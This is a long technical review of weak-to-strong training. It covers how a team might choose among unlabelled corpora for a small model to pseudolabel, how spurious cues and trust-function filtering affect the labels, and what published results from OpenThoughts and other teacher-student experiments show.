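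The review data give a fairer comparison because the task is the same in both rows, and changing the reviewers made little difference. The weak model was about 1.5 points less accurate on unfamiliar reviewers, and the strong model gained about half a point in both cases. The unfamiliar setting had more training examples, which may have hidden some of the damage. Still, the results suggest that the team shouldn't reject a corpus just because the weak model has never trained on anything like it. The decision should depend on how much the weak model's accuracy falls, which can range from almost nothing to most of its advantage over guessing.

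The team also can't assume that a small model chosen on encyclopedia articles will be the best one for abstracts. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 weak models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that their accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Two small models with the same score on encyclopedia articles could label the abstracts with very different accuracy. If they disagree on many abstracts, at least one must be making many errors there. Agreement is less informative, because both models may have learned to make the same errors.

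### Spurious cues

A bad habit often comes from a spurious cue, a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may learn to judge by the background and mistake a cow on sand for a camel. For the team's small model, the cue might be the number of words the passage and the claim share.

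*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how the share of cue-breaking examples affects the strong model. Let l be that share in the weak model's training data, u the share in the corpus it labels, and t the share in the test set. In the paper's regression setting, the weak model's error from the cue is proportional to (t − l)². If the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways and there are plenty of pseudolabels, the strong model's error from the cue is proportional to (u − l)².

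The strong model can therefore do worse than its supervisor if the corpus has a very different mix from the weak model's training data. Suppose examples that break the cue make up 40 per cent of the weak model's training data, 10 per cent of the corpus and 50 per cent of the test set. The error from the cue is proportional to 0.01 for the weak model and 0.09 for the strong one. If the cue-breaking examples differ enough from the rest, this extra error outweighs the strong model's other advantages, and the strong model remains worse even with unlimited pseudolabels.

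If word matching fails on 5 per cent of the encyclopedia pairs used to train the team's small model, then on this account a corpus in which it fails on 35 per cent would carry 36 times the penalty of one in which it fails on 10 per cent. When the two models represent the cue in similar ways, however, the best mix can differ from the weak model's training mix.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image benchmarks, where background correlated with the type of bird, animal or object, or gender correlated with apparent age. They paired five pretrained networks in various combinations of weak and strong models, and trained only the final layer of each. The strong model gained more from corpora with more cue-breaking images when the weak model had trained on a balanced mix. When the weak model had trained on the original skewed data, the strong model gained on every benchmark from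 a corpus with the same skew, and the gain shrank as the corpus became more balanced.

When the weak model was skewed, a skewed corpus that shared its bias produced a larger gain than the corpus most like the target, which is surprising because the test set was balanced. A likely reason is that the weak model labels most cue-following images correctly, and a strong model with better features can learn from them what a cow looks like. A more balanced corpus contains more images that the weak model labels wrongly, all in the same direction. These were image tasks with fixed features, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in text.

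Spurious cues also cause problems for overlap detection. The small model will usually be confident when many words match, even if the passage doesn't support the claim. The confidence cut will let such a pair through, and if it also contains a hazard ratio, the detector may flag it as an overlap point. Its label is then more likely to be wrong than a guess would be. In the earlier example of 200 flagged points, suppose 60 are of this kind and the small model mislabels 90 per cent of them. The effective sample for the hard pattern falls to about 30, compared with 79 when the 60 labels are guesses. Shin and colleagues' noise experiment didn't include points of this kind.

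The team can look for a cue like this before it has any true labels for the five corpora. It can sort the pairs in each corpus by the number of shared words and plot how often the small model labels them "supported". A steep rise would be suspicious but not conclusive, because supported claims often share words with their passages. The team could then take a few dozen pairs with many shared words and add "not" to the claim or change a number, so that the passage clearly no longer supports it. If the small model still labels these pairs "supported", it is relying on the shared words, and its confidence on that corpus is a poor guide to which examples are useful.

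## Can filtering single labels replace choosing the corpus?

A team that distrusts its small model could filter individual labels instead of ranking its corpora. For example, it could draw 10,000 pairs from each of its five corpora and discard the doubtful pseudolabels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take a similar view. They treat weak-to-strong training mainly as the problem of finding reliable pseudolabels, with the models and the training method held fixed.

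Earlier filters used the weak model's output. For example, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) filtered labels by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. But a model can be confident and wrong, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the weak model's internal activations instead.

### How a trust function works

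A trust function is a small neural network that estimates whether a pseudolabel is correct. To train one, the researchers collect the weak model's answers to questions from a labelled dataset and mark each answer right or wrong. The network learns to predict these marks from the weak model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer at the answer's final token. The researchers then use the network to score the weak model's answers on an unlabelled dataset, and train the strong model on the highest-scoring answers.

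The network's AUC is the chance that it scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5. In tests on chess puzzles with Qwen3 0.6B as the weak model, the AUC was 0.96 with the last layer and 0.77 with the first. Using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered, gave only 0.74. The AUC also rose with the amount of labelled data, from 0.76 with 100 puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

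### How much did filtering add?

For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. With OLMo2 1B supervising OLMo2 13B, the pair used earlier to compare recovery with the PGR, filtering raised the strong model's average from 74.7 to 80.9 per cent, just short of the 81.2 it reached with the same number of true labels. The average hides large differences between benchmarks:

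| Benchmark | AUC of trust function | Untrained | Random pseudolabels | Trusted pseudolabels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.00 | 65.4% | 54.2% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.00 | 84.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.00 | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| SciQ | 0.78 | 86.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| SocialIQA | 0.69 | 62.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 70.3% |

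OpenBookQA accounts for about four-fifths of the average gain from filtering. Training on random pseudolabels lowered the strong model's accuracy there by 11 points, and filtering prevented this drop. On the other four benchmarks, filtering added 1.6 points on average.

The near-perfect AUCs in the first three rows are also suspicious. MMLU comes with a training set of about 100,000 questions, which matches the size the paper gives, and its compilers took many of them from older benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If those questions stayed in the training set, the trust function was trained on the true answers to many of the questions it later scored. SciQ and SocialIQA are probably the fairer tests, and filtering added 1.7 and 1.1 points on them.

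The mathematics experiments don't have this problem. The researchers trained a trust function on MATH, a set of competition problems, and used it to filter answers to the harder Omni-MATH. They trained the strong model by reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With Qwen3 1.7B supervising Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 10.9 per cent to 19.6 with randomly chosen pseudolabels, 22.0 with filtered ones and 22.9 with true labels. The 8B model reached 26.0 per cent with random pseudolabels, and filtering added only 0.6 points.

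Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are wrong, so the researchers repeated the test with Gemma 3 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B, which is less prone to this. Llama scored 45.8 per cent on MATH problems before training. Its score fell to 43.0 with random pseudolabels, but rose to 51.1 with trusted ones and 51.7 with true labels. This is the paper's best evidence for filtering, since training on the same pool of problems harmed or helped Llama depending on which labels it learned from.

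Filtering had mixed results on chess puzzles. With Qwen3 0.6B as supervisor, it raised Qwen3 14B from 38.1 to 44.1 per cent, above the 39.9 per cent that model reached with true labels on randomly chosen puzzles. OLMo2 13B rose from 38.3 to 41.5 per cent, far below the 54.5 per cent it reached with true labels.

A trust function also needs training on a task similar to the one where it will be used. One trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.56 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, little better than chance, while functions trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark averaged 0.82. The team's encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts at least share a format, so a trust function trained on one has a reasonable chance of working on the other. The team would have to train it on encyclopedia pairs that the small model had not learned from, because the model's answers to its own training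 examples would be unusually accurate.

### What else could the true labels do?

A team with enough true labels on related data to train a trust function could instead train the large model directly on those labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. Their true-label baseline uses labels from the target benchmark, which the team is assumed not to have. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain requires a trust function and how much would come from training on the related labels.

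A filter that takes much less compute also came close to the trust function. The researchers put five solved examples in the weak model's prompt, then chose the answers it gave with the highest confidence. With this filter, OLMo2 13B scored 77.9 per cent. When Qwen3 0.6B was the supervisor, the filter came within 0.6 points of the trust function for every strong model and slightly beat it for one.

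Filtering also requires deciding how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers used true labels from the target benchmark to count the weak model's correct answers, and kept that many examples, up to 2,000. They also tried a more practical method on chess. Using 3,000 labelled puzzles, they looked for the most lenient cut-off at which an upper bound on the share of wrong labels stayed below 10 per cent. This kept about 16 per cent of the pool, and at that rate a team would need to label about 310,000 pairs to keep 50,000. The bound is strictly valid only for a cut-off fixed in advance. The researchers had tried thousands, and when they corrected for this, no cut-off qualified.

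### Replacing doubtful labels with the strong model's own

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) replace some of the labels instead of discarding examples. They use true labels from ARC to train the strong model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. When the predicted chance is above 80 per cent, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak model's label, shifted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

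The table shows the results with Qwen 1.8B supervising Qwen 14B. In the third column, the strong model learned to predict what it knew but still trained on all the weak labels.

| Task | Weak labels only | Weak labels, plus training on ARC | Selective method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
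| CosmosQA (reading) | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method gained about 2.5 points over plain training on each task. Between a third and three-quarters of that gain appeared without replacing any labels, which suggests that the true labels from ARC were useful in themselves. The method's advantage over the best competing training method on each task was at most 1 point. Its gains over plain training were larger, from 2.8 to 5.4 points, when the supervisor was the much weaker GPT-2.

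Transfer was again limited. The predictor trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on the two reading tasks, but 0.48 on grade-school mathematics, where it was no better than chance at identifying the problems the model could solve.

This method would help the team most on abstracts that report only a hazard ratio. The large model's own answer could replace the small model's guess there, but only if the large model can already interpret the ratio.

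### Keeping some of the contested labels

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, sort labels by how well the labellers agree, but deliberately keep some of the less reliable ones. They train a model to judge each step in written reasoning about biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. Several weak labellers judge every step, and the researchers check whether they agree on that step and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps. These two checks divide the steps into four groups, and the researchers choose pieces of reasoning so that each group supplies about a quarter of the steps.

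With 100,000 pieces of reasoning chosen this way, the model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 64.5 on a type of cell absent from its training data. Training on all 351,000 gave 64.0. On a different task, linking genetic variants to disease, training on the smaller set scored about 1.5 points higher. It scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower when another model wrote the reasoning. The main benefit is therefore that training takes less compute, with little change in accuracy.

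The experiments also don't show that the contested labels are necessary. Training only on steps that passed both checks gave an F1 of about 64 with 62 per cent of the labels. The team couldn't copy the method directly either, because the labellers had the true final answer to each question when they judged the steps.

### Why can easy examples work so well?

Trust functions favour easy examples. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered Omni-MATH with Qwen3 1.7B as supervisor, the easiest problems rose from 12 per cent of the pool to 57 per cent of the selection, while those in the two hardest bands fell from 67 to 12 per cent. On the overlap account, a strong model may learn little from text with only easy patterns, so the good results need explaining.

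An example with a reliable label need not be easy-only, because overlap points have reliable labels too. A moderate filter mainly removes hard-only points, much as the confidence cut does in Shin and colleagues' method. In the earlier example, removing the hard-only pairs from the news reports would raise their overlap density from 30 to 38 per cent. But if the plainest passages receive the highest trust scores, keeping only the top 48 per cent would leave no overlap points, because 48 per cent of the pairs are easy-only.

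Experiments on mathematics fit this pattern. As already described, accuracy in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The researchers then had the strong model, once trained on the filtered labels, answer the discarded questions. At one filter setting, adding back only those with consistent answers raised Llama 3 70B's score on grade-school problems from 80.1 to 81.5 per cent, while adding back all of them lowered it to 78.8. The discarded questions were therefore useful only when their answers were reliable. Adding back the consistently answered questions raised the score at all four settings tried, though never by more than 2 points.

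Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of easy puzzles from that of correct labels. They trained Qwen3 models on five sets of chess puzzles, one of which matched the difficulty of the trusted set but had pseudolabels of ordinary quality:

| Training set | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, pseudolabels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Easier puzzles, pseudolabels of ordinary quality | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
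| Trusted puzzles, pseudolabels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Random puzzles, true labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Trusted puzzles, true labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |

With true labels on both sets, the trusted puzzles, which were easier, helped the two smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, so their lower difficulty did no consistent harm. Accurate labels made a bigger difference than easier puzzles for every model except the smallest.

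The strong models also knew a lot before training. The weak chess model was right on only about 7 per cent of puzzles, yet Qwen3 14B reached 38.1 per cent after training on its unfiltered answers. Qwen3 14B probably learned mostly how to write down a move, and already had much of the skill to choose one. OLMo2 13B was also far ahead of its supervisor before training. These experiments show that clean, easy labels can bring out what a strong model already knows. They are weaker evidence on whether such labels can teach it to use an unfamiliar pattern, which is where overlap should matter most. Nobody has measured the overlap density of a set chosen by a trust function.

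### What can't a filter add?

A filter can only keep examples the team has already collected. In the earlier invented comparison, choosing news reports over encyclopedia articles raised the effective sample for the hard pattern about twentyfold, while removing the hard-only pairs from the news reports raised it by only 50%. Even with perfect labels, the encyclopedia's effective sample could not exceed 500, the number of overlap points it contained.

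Filtering would matter more relative to choosing the corpus if the corpora had similar overlap densities but many wrong labels. In the Llama experiment, for example, filtering within a single pool of problems added 8 points.

A filter that reads the weak model's hidden state may not recover many hard-only points either. If the weak model can't represent a hazard ratio, its hidden state contains nothing to distinguish a correct guess from a wrong one, so the filter can't pick out the correct pairs. The filter could do better if the weak model represents the ratio but doesn't use it in its answer. This is possible, since researchers have found signs of the correct answer in models' activations even when the output was wrong.

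No published experiment directly compares filtering with source selection. A fair test would give each method the same number of weak labels, counting those the filter discards, and would also test the two methods combined. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense for the team to first choose corpora that contain the patterns it needs, then filter moderately within them.

### Could average trust scores rank the corpora?

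The team could also apply a trust function to whole corpora: label a random sample from each and average the trust scores. No one appears to have tried this with a weak labeller. The published measurements suggest that the average would roughly estimate how accurately the weak model labels each corpus, but would be a poor predictor of how much the strong model would learn.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on calibration. If labels with a trust score of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other scores, the average score equals the share of correct labels. Calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, so it limits how far the corpus average can be off. With OLMo2 1B as the weak model, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured an error of about 6 points on SciQ and 11 on SocialIQA. If those errors ran in opposite directions, ranking the two corpora by average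 score could put the less accurately labelled one first, even if their label accuracies differed by as much as 17 points, and a larger sample would not fix this. The errors on Omni-MATH were similar, between 8 and 14 points.

Even a perfect estimate would only identify the cleanest corpus. The next table shows purity, the share of trusted labels that were correct, and how much Qwen3 14B gained from training on those labels. Qwen3 0.6B was the supervisor.

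| Benchmark | Purity | Before training | After training on trusted labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 100% | 73.2% | 80.4% | 7.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 99.6% | 92.6% | 97.6% | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.5% | 82.6% | 87.7% | 5.1 |
| SciQ | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| SocialIQA | 90.5% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 18.9 |

The benchmark with the least accurate labels produced by far the largest gain, mainly because the strong model had the most left to learn there. Label accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of how much a model will gain from training. The researchers tested each model on the benchmark it had trained on, so these figures don't show which source would be best for a common target such as the team's abstracts.

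A low average trust score would still be a useful warning. On a task with two possible answers, an average near 0.5 means the labels are probably close to guesses, so the team should find a better labeller for that corpus before spending much of its budget there.

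## How much does the choice of corpus matter in real training runs?

In the largest published comparison of corpora, the labeller was stronger than the model it trained. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared more than 60 sources of coding, mathematics and science questions in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, part of OpenThoughts, an open project on training data for reasoning models. They took 31,600 questions from each source and had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write a worked answer to every one. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on each set. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

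Every student took the same eight benchmarks: three in coding, three in mathematics and two in science. The table gives average scores in per cent, first on the benchmarks in the source's own subject and then on all eight.

| Question sources | Benchmarks | Worst source | Median source | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 in coding | Coding | 2.2 | 14.8 | 27.5 |
| | All eight | 21.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
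| 22 in mathematics | Mathematics | 38.6 | 52.8 | 58.8 |
| | All eight | 24.4 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
| 14 in science | Science | 21.1 | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| | All eight | 21.9 | 28.9 | 34.3 |

(The main text of the paper counts 21 mathematics sources, but the appendix lists 22.)

For coding, Guha and colleagues highlight a gap of 17.2 points between the best and worst sources across all eight benchmarks. CodeGolf, a Stack Exchange forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program, came first, and a set of questions about database queries came last. On the coding benchmarks alone, the gap was 25.3 points. OpenCodeReasoning, a set of competition problems, came first there, and a set of synthetic problems came last.

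The gap between the best and worst sources overstates the value of careful selection, because few teams would have picked the worst source even without it. The best source still had a large effect compared with the median one, adding about 5 points on all eight benchmarks and 6 to 13 in its own subject. Choosing harder questions within the selected sources, rather than random ones, added about 3 points in coding and 7 in mathematics. Changing the teacher added 2 or 3 points.

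Some of these differences are noise. In later experiments, Guha and colleagues repeated the run for the top-ranked source in each subject, and its score in that subject changed by 1 to 2 points. The order of the leading sources is therefore uncertain, but noise can't explain the gap between the top and bottom sources.

### What did the good sources have in common?

Guha and colleagues found no consistent advantage for human-written or synthetic questions. In mathematics, the two best sources were OpenMath-2-Math (58.8), which a language model generated, and NuminaMath (58.5), which people wrote. In science, the best were questions that a language model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks (45.3) and Stack Exchange's physics forum (43.2 to 44.1, depending on the version). Stack Exchange's biology forum scored only 34.8.

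A source's subject also did not reliably predict its benchmark scores. Training on two mathematics sources, AutoMathText and OpenMath-2-Math, gave scores of 46.6 and 45.6 on the science benchmarks, slightly above the best science source. A team that considered only science corpora would have missed some of its best options. Most of the biology sources did poorly. One of the two science benchmarks, JEEBench, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam in physics, chemistry and mathematics, so practice in calculation may have been more useful than knowledge of biology.

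Training could also make the student worse. In the paper, the untrained model averages 17.3 on the coding benchmarks, 46.3 in mathematics and 29.3 in science. Only 9 of the 27 coding sources made the student better at coding. Every mathematics and science source lowered the coding score, though nearly all of them improved the student in their own subject. Comparing the student with the untrained model is therefore important even when the labels come from a very strong model.

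### One source or a mixture?

Next, Guha and colleagues ranked the sources in each subject by average score on all eight benchmarks and mixed equal numbers of questions from the top few, keeping the total at 31,600. The table shows scores on the benchmarks in each subject.

| Sources in the mixture | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 27.3 | 55.9 | 44.8 |
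| 4 | 24.2 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 54.8 | 41.4 |
| 16 (all 14 in science) | 20.8 | 50.3 | 40.3 |

One or two sources gave the best results in every subject, but scores did not fall steadily as more were added. Across all eight benchmarks, for example, the mixture of eight mathematics sources scored 35.8, above the mixtures of two (34.3) and four (34.7). In science, one source scored 33.6 and two scored 33.7 on the same benchmarks.

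Mixing sources seems to have helped somewhat in coding and science. Individually, the 16 coding sources averaged 17.8 and the 14 science sources 36.5, and their mixtures scored 3 to 4 points higher. Including the weaker sources still lowered scores by more than the variety raised them. In mathematics, mixing had no such benefit, and the mixture of 16 sources scored about 4 points below their average. Even the two best mathematics sources, which each scored above 58 alone, scored 55.9 together.

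Mixing two corpora can be worthwhile when each is better for a different skill. Of the two coding sources, CodeGolf was better for mathematics and OpenCodeReasoning for coding. Their mixture nearly matched OpenCodeReasoning on coding, beat both on mathematics, and had a higher overall average than either.

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the OpenThoughts rankings on a different student, from the Qwen3-8B family. The student scored 40.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition when trained on only the top mathematics source, compared with 30.4 per cent when trained on ten. For coding, two sources did slightly better than one on both benchmarks. A ranking made with one student was therefore still useful for another, although Su and colleagues didn't rank the sources again.

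The results were different for agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources of tasks for models that operate a computer. For each source, they trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded attempts and tested it on three benchmarks of software repair and command-line work. The average score ranged from 2.0 to 18.8 per cent across sources. They ranked a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos third, though few people would have chosen it by topic.

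Here a mixture of four sources averaged 18.2, and the best single source averaged 16.7. That source was strong on software repair but scored only 4.5 on one of the command-line benchmarks, where the mixture scored 8.2. This fits the earlier argument for mixing corpora that teach different skills. But with 100,000 examples and a 32-billion-parameter student, eight sources were about as good as four or slightly better, while sixteen were worse on all three benchmarks.

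A good source can also run out of new questions, as the Tezos forum did at 997. When Raoof and colleagues enlarged the training set by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, performance levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. But it kept rising when they had a language model rewrite the 997 questions into more than 21,000 variants.

### Removing wrong answers made little difference

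Guha and colleagues also tested whether filtering the teacher's answers helps. They generated 63,200 answers per subject, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, training on a random half gave an average of 41.6 on the eight benchmarks, and no filter did better. Having GPT-4o-mini check each answer gave 40.0.

In coding, training on the answers kept by the best filter scored 42.3, against 39.8 for a random half, so filtering helped at a fixed size. But training on all 63,200 answers without filtering scored 42.2. In science, training on all the answers was better than using any of the filters. Guha and colleagues concluded that filtering wasn't worth the lost examples and left it out of their final recipe.

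This seems to conflict with the gains from trust functions, but most of the difference probably comes from the labeller. DeepSeek-R1 makes far fewer mistakes than a one-billion-parameter model. Its wrong answers are also long solutions that may contain many correct steps, while a wrong label from a small classifier is a single word with nothing correct in it.

The difficulty of the problems may matter too. Su and colleagues compared training on correct answers alone with training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture lowered the 2024 AIME score from 45.0 to 40.2 when the training problems were easy, but raised it from 45.6 to 47.3 when they were hard. They suggest that wrong attempts at hard problems encourage exploration, but the competition has only 30 questions, so the gain on hard problems amounts to about half a question. Tolerating a weak labeller's errors on this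 evidence would be risky.

### What would change with a weak labeller?

The OpenThoughts results show that corpora can differ greatly in value even when one capable model answers every question, but the same corpora might not be best if a weak model wrote the answers. The preference for hard questions is the clearest example of a result that might not carry over. The best selection method in coding was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, and in mathematics and science it was to keep the questions to which a model gave the longest responses. With a weak labeller, the same rules could select the questions it labels worst.

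Guha and colleagues also ranked the sources on benchmarks with known answers. The ranking required a training run for each source and about two million answers from DeepSeek-R1 in total. The team with five corpora could do five small runs, but it has few true labels on scientific abstracts to check the results against.

These rankings may make small corpora look better than they would be for a team using a weak classifier. When a source had fewer than 31,600 questions, Guha and colleagues repeated its questions to reach that number. DeepSeek-R1 can write a different solution each time it sees a question, and in their later experiments, 16 answers per question often worked about as well as one answer each to more questions. A classifier would give a repeated question the same label each time.

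### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, by 9 points on one coding benchmark and by 8 and 23 points on the two science benchmarks. Yet QwQ-32B was the better teacher in Guha and colleagues' experiments. Its students averaged 1.9 points higher with coding questions, 2.6 with mathematics questions and 3.2 with science questions. (The appendix gives lower scores for DeepSeek-R1's coding and mathematics students, which would widen the first two gaps to 6.2 and 3.6.)

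Su and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using questions from OpenThoughts' own final dataset. They compared QwQ-32B with the original DeepSeek-R1 and with R1-0528, a later and stronger version:

| Student's score on | QwQ-32B as teacher | Original DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.7% | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.1% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 44.4% | 50.9% | 53.1% |

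The strongest teacher was best throughout. The only direct disagreement is over QwQ-32B and the original DeepSeek-R1, and even that result was split, because QwQ-32B did better on the 2025 competition. Since the questions came from the same collection, the different student is more likely than the data to explain the disagreement.

Correct answers from different teachers can differ in how well they train a student. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) had three models answer the same 1.89 million questions, kept only the answers that passed an automatic check, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on each set. On the 2025 AIME, the student trained on answers from AM-Thinking-v1 scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 62.2 for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 52.8 for DeepSeek-R1. AM-Thinking-v1 was the researchers' own model, so an independent replication would be useful. But a gap of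 nearly 20 points between sets of verified answers is hard to attribute to wrong labels, so the form of the solutions must have mattered.

In the agent experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on the benchmarks but produced the worst student, which averaged 11.9 per cent. GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model, produced a student that averaged 18.2 per cent. Strong agents may finish tasks in fewer visible steps, which would leave the student less to imitate. Raoof and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that removing attempts with fewer than five turns gave better results than the other filters they tried.

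All these "weaker" teachers were still much better at the tasks than their students. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied teachers that really were weaker, but in pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, or word pieces. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by about half a percentage point, or 1.3 per cent in relative terms. Lu and Liu tried six settings for each teacher and reported the best, which makes small gains like this one more likely to appear.

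Very strong teachers helped less. An 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's accuracy by 4.3 per cent after 30 billion tokens of training but by only 2.8 per cent after 300 billion. Lu and Liu attribute this to a poor fit between an overtrained large teacher and a small student.

Their result is weak support for pseudolabelling, because the student always had the real next word as well as the teacher's prediction. For the weakest teachers, the best setting gave the real text 80 per cent of the weight. Having the real next word is like having a true label for every example, which a team that needs a weak labeller doesn't have. The study also used a single training corpus, so it can't show which sources suit a weak teacher.

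### Does the best corpus change with the labeller?

No published experiment appears to have repeated a full ranking of sources with a second teacher. Guha and colleagues ranked theirs with DeepSeek-R1 and changed the teacher only after they had chosen the sources. But they tried three teachers on their selected coding, mathematics and science questions and tested every student on all the benchmarks. Their results can therefore serve as a small test with three corpora:

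| Benchmarks | Teacher | Mathematics questions | Coding questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | QwQ-32B | 53.2 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Science | DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| Science | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 38.2 | 37.2 | 36.4 |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 52.1 | 28.8 |

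With DeepSeek-R1 as teacher, science questions gave the best score on the science benchmarks, but only narrowly (48.5, against 46.7 for mathematics questions, according to the appendix). With QwQ-32B, mathematics questions beat science questions on those benchmarks by 5 points. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the worst teacher, coding questions even produced a higher mathematics score than mathematics questions did, although that difference could be due to chance.

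So the best corpus can change with the labeller, even among labellers stronger than the student. The effect could well be larger with weak labellers, whose accuracy can vary widely between corpora. This gives the team another reason to rank its corpora again if it replaces its small model.

The training method can also change how corpora rank. SWE-Smith, a set of software repair tasks, was the best of Raoof and colleagues' 95 sources when the student imitated a teacher. With reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a program checks them, it ranked sixth of eight. SWE-Smith was at some disadvantage in that comparison, because the model had already trained on it before the reinforcement learning began.

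### Corpora labelled by an equal or weaker model

The closest evidence where the labeller is no stronger than the student comes from self-training, an older method. Researchers train a model on true labels, have it label new data, and then train a new model of the same or larger size on both the true labels and the model's labels. Keeping the true labels in the training set limits the damage from the first model's wrong labels.

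*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) includes a rare comparison of two sources of unlabelled images for the same target, JFT (a private Google collection) and YFCC100M (a public one). For most model sizes, the accuracies differed by at most about 0.3 points. Both collections are huge and varied, so each could probably supply enough suitable pictures of every kind of object. Choosing between two broad collections may matter much less than choosing between a broad one and a narrow one.

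A corpus can help even when it looks different from the target. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained a model on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, to find every object in a photograph. They then used it to label ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one main object. Adding the pseudolabelled ImageNet pictures raised the score from 44.3 to 45.6 with all the COCO labels, and from 30.7 to 34.1 with a fifth of them. Pre-training on ImageNet with its original human labels, which name the main object but don't locate the others, lowered the score with all the COCO labels from 44.3 to 43.3. Imperfect labels for the right task were therefore more useful than human labels for a different one. Zoph and colleagues also used Open Images as a source, but with a different model, so the gains don't show which source was better.

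In speech recognition, the same labeller can do better on one corpus than on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training* (2020) used a labeller trained on people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. Training on its pseudolabels for TED talks closed about 80 per cent of the gap in error rate between the labeller and a model trained on true transcripts. For telephone calls, which are much less like newspaper text, the figure was 61 to 65 per cent. The error rate on calls still fell by 22.4 percentage points, because it had started so high. The researchers tested each model on the kind of speech it had just trained on, so the results don't show which corpus would be better if both models had the same target.

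A later experiment in speech translation points to warning signs that a team can check in advance. *Joint Speech Transcription and Translation* (2022) trained a model on one collection of recordings, CoVoST, and used it to label another, MuST-C. The pseudolabels were poor. The new recordings were generally longer and used different vocabulary, and counteracting this mismatch improved the labels. The team with five corpora can compare their passage lengths and vocabulary with those of its encyclopedia articles before labeling any pairs.

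## How many true labels and pilot runs does a sound choice need?

The team can estimate overlap density without true labels, which is much of its appeal. But no label-free score can be reliable in every case, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with opposite rankings of the corpora.

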